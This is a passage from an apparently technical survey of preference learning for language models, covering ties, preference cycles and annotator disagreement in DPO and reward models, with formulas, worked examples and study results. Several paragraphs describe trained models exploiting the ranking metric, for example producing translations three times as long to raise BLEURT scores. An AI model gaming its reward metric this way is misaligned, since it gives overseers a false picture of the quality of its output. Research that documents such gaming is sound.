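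Most of the losses also did better with more than two candidates per input, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) and *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) also train on ranked lists. But LiPO's scores require comparing every pair, so doubling the list from 8 to 16 candidates raises the number of comparisons from 28 to 120. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the scores from only some of the pairs, and Reasoning Arena later did this.

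## Handling ties and near-ties

Neither ranking signal handles two equally good candidates well. A reference metric rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score, so sorting by score ranks one above the other even when the gap is a meaningless 0.01. A labeller who has no preference but is forced to choose picks more or less at random, and the dataset records that choice as a win.

Random labels on tied pairs can be detected only by labeling the pairs again, and they limit any scorer's measured accuracy. If a fifth of the pairs are ties, even a perfect judge will match only about 90% of the labels, since it can do no better than chance on that fifth.

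### What a tie can mean

Tie rates vary widely when labellers are allowed to declare ties. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing LLM judges, annotators called 2% of Hindi pairs and 33.5% of Urdu pairs ties on overall quality. On naturalness, the rate was 2.5% for Hindi and 95.1% for French. Gaps this large probably reflect differences in the annotators' habits as well as in the responses. On safety, at least 85% of pairs were ties in every language, presumably because most of the responses were harmless.

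Two studies of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, disagree on whether evenly matched models tie more often. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that they do, with a median tie rate of 11.4% across all pairs of models with enough votes and 21.1% across closely matched pairs. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 160,000 votes, of which 30–40% were ties, and found that the gap between the models' ratings had almost no effect on whether a vote was a tie. The prompt mattered more. Ties were 37% more likely on the prompts that GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective.

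Averaging may explain part of the disagreement, since an effect that is weak in single votes can be clear in averages over hundreds of them. The overall tie rates also differ so much that the two studies may have counted ties differently.

Tang and colleagues conclude that a draw is poor evidence that two models are equally able, and found that ratings predicted votes slightly better when draws were ignored. This is more of a problem for leaderboards than for training, because two answers may really be equal when a question is so easy that both are right. But a team that discards ties will lose more of its easy and objective prompts than of its hard and subjective ones.

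A tie can also mean that the rater couldn't decide. A judge prompt in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) has one tie option that covers both outputs of equal quality and cases where the judge can't tell which is better. With an option like that, someone who knows no tax law would give two answers about tax the same label as an expert who had checked both and found them equally good. Only the expert's label is evidence that the answers are equal. A separate "can't tell" option would keep the two apart, and the team could send those pairs to a better-qualified rater. (A split vote among confident annotators can look like a tie too, but it needs different treatment.)

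### Discarding ties or keeping them as wins

Developers commonly discard ties and near-ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the technical reports on Llama 3 and Qwen2, two families of open models. Llama 3's developers ran direct preference optimization (DPO) only on pairs whose winner was labeled "better" or "significantly better", and dropped pairs of similar responses. Qwen2's developers sampled several responses per prompt and kept the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest, so they rarely trained on close pairs.

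Discarding ties is cheap when a model does the labelling, but with human labels at a dollar each and 35% ties, each usable label costs about $1.54. Discarding ties also makes test results look more decisive. If a system wins 45 comparisons, loses 35 and ties 20, its lead is 10 percentage points with the ties included and 12.5 without them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* describes estimates that leave out ties as a best case for how easily a test can separate two models.

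A team can instead record each tie as a win for one of the candidates, which happens by default when labellers are forced to choose. Stiennon and colleagues got a gain from keeping low-confidence labels, but this only weakly supports keeping ties, because low-confidence labels may still be right more often than not, whereas a coin flip contains no information about which candidate is better.

### Two models that allow ties

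The remaining option is to replace the Bradley–Terry model, which has no outcome for a tie, with a model that allows ties. Chen and colleagues use two extensions of Bradley–Terry from the statistics literature.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that judges can't perceive very small differences. Let d be the true difference in score, r(A) − r(B), and suppose that a judge perceives d plus some random error. Under Bradley–Terry, the judge picks A whenever the perceived difference is above zero. Under Rao–Kupper, the judge picks A only if it is above a threshold α, picks B only if it is below −α, and otherwise declares a tie. This gives

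P(A wins) = sigmoid(d − α)

P(B wins) = sigmoid(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins) = (ν² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

where ν is e raised to the power α. With ν = 1 the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With ν = 3 the threshold is about 1.1. Two equal candidates then each win with probability sigmoid(−1.1), or 0.25, and tie half the time. If A leads by 2, it wins with probability sigmoid(0.9), or 0.71, and loses with probability sigmoid(−3.1), or 0.04, which leaves 0.25 for a tie.

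Rao–Kupper changes the odds between winning and losing. At a lead of 2, Bradley–Terry makes A about 7.4 times as likely to win as to lose, while Rao–Kupper with ν = 3 makes it 16.5 times as likely, because the threshold removes a larger share of the weaker candidate's wins. Davidson's model, from 1970, keeps the Bradley–Terry odds. It also makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. If a and b are the candidates' strengths, meaning e raised to their scores, then

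P(A wins) = a ÷ (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) ÷ (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

Setting ν = 0 gives Bradley–Terry, and setting ν = 1 makes equal candidates tie half the time. The table shows A's chances of a win, tie and loss, with both models set to that tie rate.

| A's lead | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper (ν = 3) | Davidson (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / – / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 |
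| 1 | 0.73 / – / 0.27 | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.47 / 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.88 / – / 0.12 | 0.71 / 0.25 / 0.04 | 0.53 / 0.39 / 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 / – / 0.02 | 0.95 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.78 / 0.21 / 0.01 |

Chen and colleagues assumed that equal candidates tie half the time and did not tune this rate. For a tie rate t, the Rao–Kupper parameter ν is (1 + t) ÷ (1 − t), so a rate of 20% would give ν = 1.5. The *PRIMEAPE* figures suggest that one value may not suit every group of labellers, so a team that pools labels from several groups might need to estimate ν for each group.

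### How the treatment of ties changes the scores

Suppose that judges really do follow one of these models, and that a team fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model to their labels. With unlimited data, the margin it learns will be the logarithm of the odds of winning in the dataset. Discarding ties leaves only the wins and losses, while a forced choice adds half of the ties to each side. For a true margin of 2, the reward model would learn these values:

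| Treatment of ties | Judges follow Rao–Kupper (ν = 3) | Judges follow Davidson (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Record coin flips as wins | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Fit the model the judges follow | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Breaking ties at random shrinks the margin between candidates' scores, while discarding ties widens it or leaves it unchanged. Neither method changes the order of the candidates, so a team that only sorts by score can ignore the difference. The choice matters more in DPO or reinforcement learning, where the size of the margin affects how far the model moves from its starting point.

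Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived the shrinkage for the Rao–Kupper case and proposed a correction for datasets that contain only forced choices. During training, they calculate the true margin that would have produced the model's current margin, and adjust the loss by the difference. On Anthropic's conversation dataset, the correction raised a very small model's accuracy at predicting the human label from 53.3% to 60.4%. With a larger model, two LLM judges preferred the corrected version's responses in 56% and 54% of decided comparisons. But the dataset has no ties from which to estimate ν, so the researchers tried several values and kept the one with the highest test accuracy, which somewhat inflates the accuracy gain.

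They also prompted Llama 3 and Qwen2 to label whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Llama 3 labeled 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. Both models labeled ties far less often than Chatbot Arena's users did, so a team shouldn't assume that a model prompted this way will find the ties that people would.

### Training a generator on ties

DPO uses Bradley–Terry to turn a margin into a probability, so replacing it is straightforward. The margin d is still β times the difference between the two candidates' log-probability gains since training began. With Rao–Kupper, the losses are

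loss for a win = −ln sigmoid(d − α)

loss for a tie = −ln sigmoid(d − α) − ln sigmoid(−d − α) − ln(ν² − 1)

The loss for a tie is lowest when the margin d is zero, so training on tied pairs moves the margin towards zero. With ν = 3, the loss is 0.69 at zero and 1.40 at a margin of 2 in either direction. The loss for a win is the DPO loss shifted by α, which gives clear pairs a larger gradient weight than in DPO. At the start of training, the weight is 0.75, compared with 0.5 in DPO.

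A margin of zero does not mean that the two candidates should become equally probable. If γ is the true chance that people prefer A to B, the ideal DPO model satisfies

P(A) ÷ P(B) = [P₀(A) ÷ P₀(B)] × [γ ÷ (1 − γ)]^(1/β)

where P₀ is the starting model's probability. For a true tie γ is 0.5, the last factor is 1, and the ratio stays where it was. Suppose the starting model gives A a log-probability of −60 and B −55. B is then about 148 times as probable as A, perhaps because it uses a more common wording, and if people like the two equally there is no reason to change that. By contrast, if 75% of people prefer A and β is 0.1, the ideal model multiplies the ratio by 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000. Each tie therefore acts as a constraint that holds the model near its starting point.

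### What happened when ties went in

Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. They had no human-labelled ties, so they had to construct them.

For Chinese–English translation, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter model to generate 32 translations of each source sentence, then scored them with BLEURT, a neural metric that compares a translation with a reference. They treated the highest- and lowest-scoring translations as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs in all. They built a much smaller French–English set the same way. For TL;DR, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO on all the human labels, then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each post as a tie, which gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the total.

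They then trained models using plain DPO, with and without the tied pairs, and using the two tie-aware versions, with the tied pairs included. Plain DPO needs a winner in each pair, so for tied pairs in translation they chose the candidate with the slightly higher score. The table shows the best result for each method over a range of values of β. Divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, calculated as the average amount by which training raised the log-probability of the trained model's own outputs.

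| Training | BLEURT, Chinese–English | Divergence | Win rate against TL;DR references | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs | 67.1 | 29 | 71.5% | 57 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18 | 69.5% | 71 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13 | 71.5% | 54 |

In Chinese–English translation, adding ties to the training data lowered plain DPO's score by half a BLEURT point. The tie-aware versions' scores did not fall, and those models moved less than half as far from the starting model. On TL;DR, a reward model judged only 256 summaries per system, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points and the best results are indistinguishable. Comparing systems at similar divergence from the starting model is more informative. At a divergence of about 12,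 the tie-aware versions won 68% of the time, while plain DPO trained on clear pairs won 64% at a divergence of 10 and 63% at 27. The tie-aware versions also won more often at lower divergences.

A smaller divergence is useful because models that move far from the starting model often do so by exploiting the ranking signal. The translation table leaves out a plain DPO model that scored 67.7 on BLEURT at a divergence of 174. Its translations were three times as long as the references, and their COMET scores were well below the starting model's.

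The French–English results are less favourable. All four methods reached about 76.5 BLEURT, and adding ties barely lowered plain DPO's score. With β between 0.5 and 1.2, the Rao–Kupper models wrote translations 20% to 57% longer than the references, although their divergence was only 11 to 13. BLEURT barely changed, but BLEU fell from about 39 for the best plain DPO models to between 24 and 31. Modelling ties therefore did not reliably prevent the model from exploiting the metric, at least with a training set this small.

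The translation experiments provide little evidence about human preferences, because a reference metric, BLEURT, determined the clear pairs, the ties and the final score. A person might have had a clear favourite in a pair that BLEURT treated as a tie. On TL;DR, people labelled the pairs, but a model's margins determined which ones counted as ties, even though a labeller had picked a winner in each. Chen and colleagues checked these ties by swapping the winner and loser in every tied pair. Plain DPO then won 60.9% of comparisons instead of 58.6%, so the original labels on those pairs seem to have carried little information.

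For clear pairs, the Rao–Kupper loss equals the DPO loss with a fixed extra margin of α. None of the four systems uses that margin on clear pairs alone, so some of the advantage over plain DPO may come from the margin rather than the ties.

In the published version, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the tie-aware losses also beat DPO in further translation tests and in mathematical reasoning. Chen's conference slides define a tie in the new translation tests as a pair that different metrics ranked differently, and a tie in mathematics as a random pair of solutions to a problem on which all eight of the model's sampled solutions were correct. The mathematical definition requires only the right answer to each problem, and it lets training use problems where a correctness check finds no difference between solutions.

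### Ties between candidates that differ in style

A model trained with DPO only on clear pairs can form strong preferences where none exist. Chen and colleagues found that such a model, given new translation pairs with nearly equal BLEURT scores, usually assigned one candidate almost all the probability of winning. Their tie-aware models kept the reward margins on those pairs close to zero.

Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, argue that ties can correct this in plain DPO as well. They either choose the winner of each tied pair at random or include the pair twice, once with each candidate as the winner. Including it twice gives a loss of −ln sigmoid(d) − ln sigmoid(−d), which is lowest when the margin d is zero. Apart from a constant, this is the Rao–Kupper loss for a tie with the threshold set to zero.

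The researchers tested the method by training a 1-billion-parameter model to choose between hotels. Price, location, star rating and amenities determined the right choice, but irrelevant details such as lobby size almost always predicted it during training. When the researchers reversed that link in a test, a model trained only on clear pairs chose correctly 64% of the time. Adding tied pairs that differed widely in the irrelevant details raised this to 87%, while accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed at 92%. Tied pairs that differed little in those details raised it only to 77% with the same amount of data.

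The test is synthetic and the model is small, but the mechanism applies to the cast-iron pan example. If labellers tend to prefer longer answers because those are usually more complete, a model trained on clear pairs may learn to favour length itself. A tie between the short answer and the detailed one counteracts this, so a team that discards its ties loses that correction, even when it has already paid for the label.

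## Detecting and handling cycles in preferences

Scores can represent a tie, because two candidates can have the same score, but they can't represent a cycle. If A scored higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, then A would have to score higher than itself. ROUGE, BLEU and reward models can't produce a cycle because they give each candidate one number, whereas pairwise judgements can because each comparison is a separate decision.

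Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some set of scores matches all of the majority's choices unless those choices contain a cycle or an exact tie. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. A team therefore only needs to check triples, but it needs labels for all three pairs in each triple. It can't detect any cycles in a dataset with one labelled pair per input.

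### Where cycles come from

The simplest source of cycles is random error. A labeller who thinks A is better than B and B is better than C may misread an answer and pick C over A.

A judge who weighs several criteria can produce a cycle without making a mistake. HelpSteer3, for example, has a rule that an apparent tie goes to the shorter response. Suppose A is long and very helpful, C is short and less helpful, and B is in between on both. An annotator who can't see a difference in helpfulness between A and B, or between B and C, will prefer B to A and C to B because the preferred response is shorter each time. If the larger difference between A and C is visible, the same annotator will prefer A to C, which completes a cycle even though all three labels follow the instructions.

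Majority voting can produce a cycle even when every labeller is consistent. Suppose the model writes a third answer to the cast-iron pan question, in a friendlier tone, and three labellers rank the answers like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | Short | Detailed | Friendly |
| Labeller 2 | Detailed | Friendly | Short |
| Labeller 3 | Friendly | Short | Detailed |

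Labellers 1 and 3 prefer the short answer to the detailed one. Labellers 1 and 2 prefer the detailed answer to the friendly one, and labellers 2 and 3 prefer the friendly answer to the short one. Each answer loses one comparison by two to one, so no answer beats both of the others, a result known as the Condorcet paradox.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters choosing between language models. It reports a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of knowledge. However, a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle under any of 20 sets of three measures, so the result doesn't show that a typical trio of models forms a cycle.

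### How many cycles random error produces

Reports of cycles rarely say how many to expect by chance. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and a judge gets each comparison right with probability p, independently of the others. Two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. In one, the judge gets only A against C wrong, and in the other, the judge gets only A against C right. The chance of a cycle is therefore

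p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

| Chance of getting each pair right | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (coin flips) | 25% |
| 0.65 | 23% |
| 0.73 | 20% |
| 0.85 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 5% |

The formula assumes equal accuracy on every pair, but A and C are the furthest apart and should be the easiest to compare. If a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and is right 73% of the time on each neighbouring pair, it will be right 88% of the time on A against C, and the cycle rate falls from 20% to 13%. If A and B are equally good and both beat C 95% of the time, the average accuracy is 80%. The formula then gives a cycle rate of 16%, but the true rate is under 5%. As long as the judge is at least as accurate on A against C as on the other two pairs, random error can't push the expected rate above 25%.

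A team can estimate the baseline without knowing the true order, because two independent labels for the same pair disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), twice the expected cycle rate. On TL;DR summaries from the large supervised model, two labellers disagreed about 29% of the time. Random error could therefore produce cycles in up to about 15% of triples, even if every labeller had the same order in mind.

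Collecting more labels helps separate error from real cycles. At 73% accuracy, taking the majority of nine labels per pair cuts the expected cycle rate from 20% to 6%. If a large population is instead split equally among the three rankings in the table above, 33% of triples form a cycle when one random person labels each pair, and 63% do when nine people label each pair.

Repeated labels from one person can also show whether the cycle occurs within that person's own judgments. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using cycles to measure an annotator's consistency without asking about the same pair twice. This method works only if the annotator applies the same criteria throughout.

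### Measured rates for LLM judges

Two studies measured how often LLM judges form cycles among three answers to the same question. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, used questions that need an explanation of several sentences. They asked each judge about each pair three times and kept the majority verdict. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* used general instructions and four sets of three models, some closely matched and some far apart. The researchers showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged its preferences.

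| Judge | Study | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 15.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | *Investigating Non-Transitivity* | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | *Investigating Non-Transitivity* | 20.9–22.9% |

All five judges are now well behind the best models. The two sets of figures also aren't quite comparable, because Jahan and colleagues left out triples in which the first two verdicts made the third irrelevant, for example when B had already beaten both A and C. This raises the cycle rate, so coin flips would produce cycles in at least 33% of their triples instead of 25%.

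A low cycle rate shows that a judge is consistent, but not that its choices are correct. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer would never form a cycle. In that study, GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 69% of pairs, barely more than the other two judges.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles is close to that of coin flips, largely because of position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the two answers changed its verdict on at least one of the three pairs. GPT-4-Turbo was less biased, but it also formed more cycles where its position bias was stronger. Averaging over both orders, instead of picking one at random, cut its cycles by 17% to 44%. Some cycles remained even where the order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles, and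 allowing ties increased both.

The same study found that model rankings depended on the opponent. Leaderboards often rank models by their win rate against one baseline model. When the researchers tried each of 20 models as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. No three models formed a cycle in their average win rates, but the win rates didn't fit a single scale. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o did so 68% of the time. Differences this small can reorder closely matched models, though some may be sampling noise. A training method that ranks candidates only by their results against one baseline could have the same problem.

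Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a far higher figure of 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of responses that belong to any cycle, and one inconsistent verdict can put many responses in a cycle. If a judge ranks seven responses consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, all seven belong to a cycle, although only 5 of the 35 triples are cycles.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether random error could explain inconsistent preferences. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: judging jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If each model had a single ranking and deviated from it only through random error, a model that usually picked A over B and B over C should have picked A over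 C at least as often as it made either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule significantly more often than chance would allow, even when the wording and order of the question were fixed.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several orderings, each consistent, as a group of voters would. In one cycle, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But a model can violate the Bradley–Terry formula without a cycle. If it picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 80% of the time, it violates the formula but still has a clear order. The study is therefore better evidence against the exact formula than for frequent cycles.

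### Measured rates for people

Comparable figures for people are scarce. Jahan and colleagues compiled 1.3 million human preference labels but reported cycle rates only for the LLM judges. The best evidence on people comes from comparisons of translation systems over many sentences, not of candidate outputs for a single input.

In *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, Lopez (2012) examined 25 sets of human rankings from WMT's 2010 and 2011 evaluations, turning each assessor's ranking of translations into pairwise votes between systems. In 16 of the 25 sets, the majority verdicts contained at least one cycle. Two of the other nine compared only two systems, which can't form a cycle.

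These cycles look much like random error. The worst set, for French to English, had 24 systems. Lopez searched for the order that contradicted the fewest votes, and it still went against the majority on 24 pairs of systems. But 11 of those majorities were by a single vote and none was by more than six, with an average of about 28 comparisons per pair. With 24 systems there are 2,024 triples, so even a small error rate makes some cycles almost inevitable.

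The WMT organisers later stopped relying on a total ranking. In slides on the 2015 translation task, they called such a ranking "somewhat bogus", citing Lopez's cycles and the similarity of many systems. They repeatedly resampled the judgements to see how much each system's rank changed, then grouped the systems into clusters. A team could cluster candidates the same way and train only on pairs from different clusters.

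### A proof that cycles are almost certain

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of candidates grows. They assume at least three labellers, each with a strict ranking of all n candidates. Every labeller draws that ranking at random from a Plackett–Luce model, in which each candidate has a positive weight (e raised to its score). The weights must stay between two fixed limits however many candidates there are. The probability that the majority verdicts contain a cycle is then at least

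1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂ × n)

where the constants c₁ and c₂ are positive and depend on the number of labellers and the limits on the weights. The researchers conclude that reward models can't fully represent human preferences.

The proof gives less reason to abandon reward models than this suggests. Under these assumptions, the whole population's pairwise preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so a reward model could represent them perfectly. The cycles appear because a small panel's majority can differ from the population's when two candidates are close. With fixed limits on the weights, a large set must contain many close candidates, and the theorem requires only one cycle anywhere in the set.

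Small sets of candidates tend to produce few majority cycles. Liu and colleagues simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three candidates, and about 6% produced a majority cycle. Three labellers who rank three candidates at random also produce one about 6% of the time, in 12 of 216 combinations. At that rate, eight candidates would have cycles in about 3 of their 56 triples, and labellers who share some preferences would usually produce fewer.

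### Keeping a single score

The simplest way to handle a cycle is to fit a Bradley–Terry score and accept the error. In the three-labeller example, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair when the true share is 67%. DPO similarly treats a cycle of three equally weighted labels as a three-way tie, because their total loss is lowest when all three margins are zero. This is sensible if the candidates are close and the cycle came from random error, but it loses more information if each majority is large.

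A single score can also average out some of the inconsistency. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* fitted Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons between all 20 models. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.964 with human rankings, up from 0.950 when the models were compared with only one baseline.

Some teams clean the labels before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for example, corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles. Yu and colleagues removed about 20% of the labels they collected from Qwen2.5-Max and trained a smaller judge on the rest. Compared with a judge trained on all the labels, it placed fewer responses in cycles (50.5% instead of 64.3%), but its agreement with people was only 0.6 points higher.

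### Preference models that can represent cycles

A model that reads both candidates, like the ranking model in SLiC-HF, can represent a cycle, but it has to compare every pair to reveal all of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid that cost with the General Preference Model (GPM). It reads each candidate once and gives it several numbers instead of one. In the smallest version, A gets the numbers A₁ and A₂, and

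log-odds that A beats B = A₁ × B₂ − A₂ × B₁

Swapping the candidates reverses the sign. If the second number is the same for every candidate, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Otherwise it can represent a cycle. For example, if A is at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87), evenly spaced on a circle, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 0.87, or a 70% chance.

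Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles from a dataset that rates responses on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted 50% to 63%. This shows that GPM can learn cyclic preferences, but because the cycles were artificial, it doesn't show that cycles are common in people's preferences.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, GPM raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench measures how often a model picks the better response in separate pairs, which can't form cycles, so the gains probably come from GPM's extra flexibility.

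Zhang and colleagues got mixed results when they used GPM to train a text generator. In all 12 of their comparisons, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the generator's answers more often after training with GPM than with a Bradley–Terry reward model. But the GPM answers were longer, and after a correction for length, GPM led in only 2 comparisons.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a limit of GPM. On the circle, a candidate can beat only those within half a turn ahead of it, so no candidate can beat all three members of a cycle. Adding dimensions helps, but for any fixed number of them, some cycle leaves no room for a candidate that beats every member. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary score:

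log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term

A candidate with a high enough score r can now beat everything in the cycle. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split comparison data into transitive and cyclic parts in a similar way. For three candidates, a team can do this by hand by adding the log-odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The sum is zero under Bradley–Terry. Otherwise, a third of the sum is the cyclic part of each pair's log-odds.

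HRC's gains on real data are small. On RewardBench 2, a harder test, it beat the best of the Bradley–Terry and GPM versions by 1.2 points with the smaller model and 0.9 with the larger. Removing one component from a version of HRC raised its score by 0.6 points, so gains this small may be partly noise.

Huang and colleagues report larger gains in text generation. On a set of difficult prompts, a generator trained with HRC won 46.8% of comparisons, against 40.9% for one trained with Bradley–Terry scores. However, they also changed the training schedule, which in round t multiplies the ordinary score by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic term has no effect in the first round and only 42% of its full weight in the third, so these results are weak evidence of whether modelling cycles helps.

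### Nash learning

If preferences contain a cycle, there may be no best output to train towards. Munos and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, change the goal. They look for a model that no other model beats on average, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium:

choose the model π that maximises its lowest win rate against any opponent π′

Every model wins half the time against itself, so the best possible win rate against a model's strongest opponent is 50%. In the cast-iron pan example, a model that always gave the short answer would win only a third of the time against one that always gave the friendly answer. A model that gave each of the three answers a third of the time would win half the time against any opponent.

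Training uses a preference model that estimates the chance that a person would prefer one output to another. The generator and an opponent each write an output. The generator's reward is its estimated chance of winning, and a penalty keeps it near its starting point. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the game has exactly one solution with this penalty. According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, if people could judge outputs immediately, their verdicts could replace the preference model and avoid its errors. Munos and colleagues tried the method on text summarisation.

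The change of goal matters only in some cases. Liu and colleagues prove that if one output beats every other by a majority, then without the penalty the Nash solution is always to write that output, even if the others form a cycle. If no output does, the solution mixes at least three outputs. They count this variety as an advantage because it keeps answers that a minority prefers. But two users who ask the same question may then get answers that differ in quality by their own standards.

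### Whether to model cycles

None of this evidence shows that real cycles, as opposed to random error, are common among a few candidates for one input. The cycle rates for LLM judges are all below the 25% that error alone can produce, and the human cycles in Lopez's data involve very small majorities. Models that represent cycles have produced small or uncertain gains, so a Bradley–Terry score is a reasonable default.

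A team with reason to expect real cycles, perhaps because its labellers want very different things, can test for them before changing its method. It could label all three pairs in 200 triples, then collect eight more labels for each pair in the triples that form a cycle. If 30 triples do, the first stage takes 600 labels and the second 720. If most of the cycles disappear, better labels will help more than a new preference model. If they persist with clear majorities, there is a real conflict that a single score can't represent, and the team should find out whether it is between people or between criteria.

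## Deciding what to do when annotators disagree

ROUGE always gives the same score for the same candidate and reference. This makes it look more objective than it is, because a different person would have written a different reference, which could have put another candidate first, as in the cast-iron pan example. Preference labels show this kind of disagreement only when at least two people judge the same pair. One label per pair hides it as completely as a single reference does.

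### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate between two people, or raw agreement, can look high simply because one label is very common. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people judge which response is more helpful in each of 100 pairs, without ties, and each picks response A half the time. Two others judge which response is safer, with ties allowed, and each marks 90 ties, 5 wins for A and 5 wins for B.

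| | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Safety | 84% | 81.5% | 0.14 |

Chance agreement for safety is 0.90² + 0.05² + 0.05². The safety labellers agree more often, but nearly always because both say "tie". *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a real case with four language models as raters. They agreed on whether an answer was faithful 84.3% of the time and on whether it was correct 94.2% of the time. Chance agreement was 74.7% for both, so the kappas were 0.38 and 0.77.

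Unlike Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters and missing labels. Both statistics can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of two steps on a scale counts four times as much as a disagreement of one step.

How ties are treated also matters. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing AI-generated research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the other 46%, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. None of these statistics shows why people disagreed.

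### Why annotators split

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets whose creators had previously published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between each person's two ratings as their preference. They counted a pair as *diverging* if annotators preferred different responses, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference.

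By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Agreement between annotators, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

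| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
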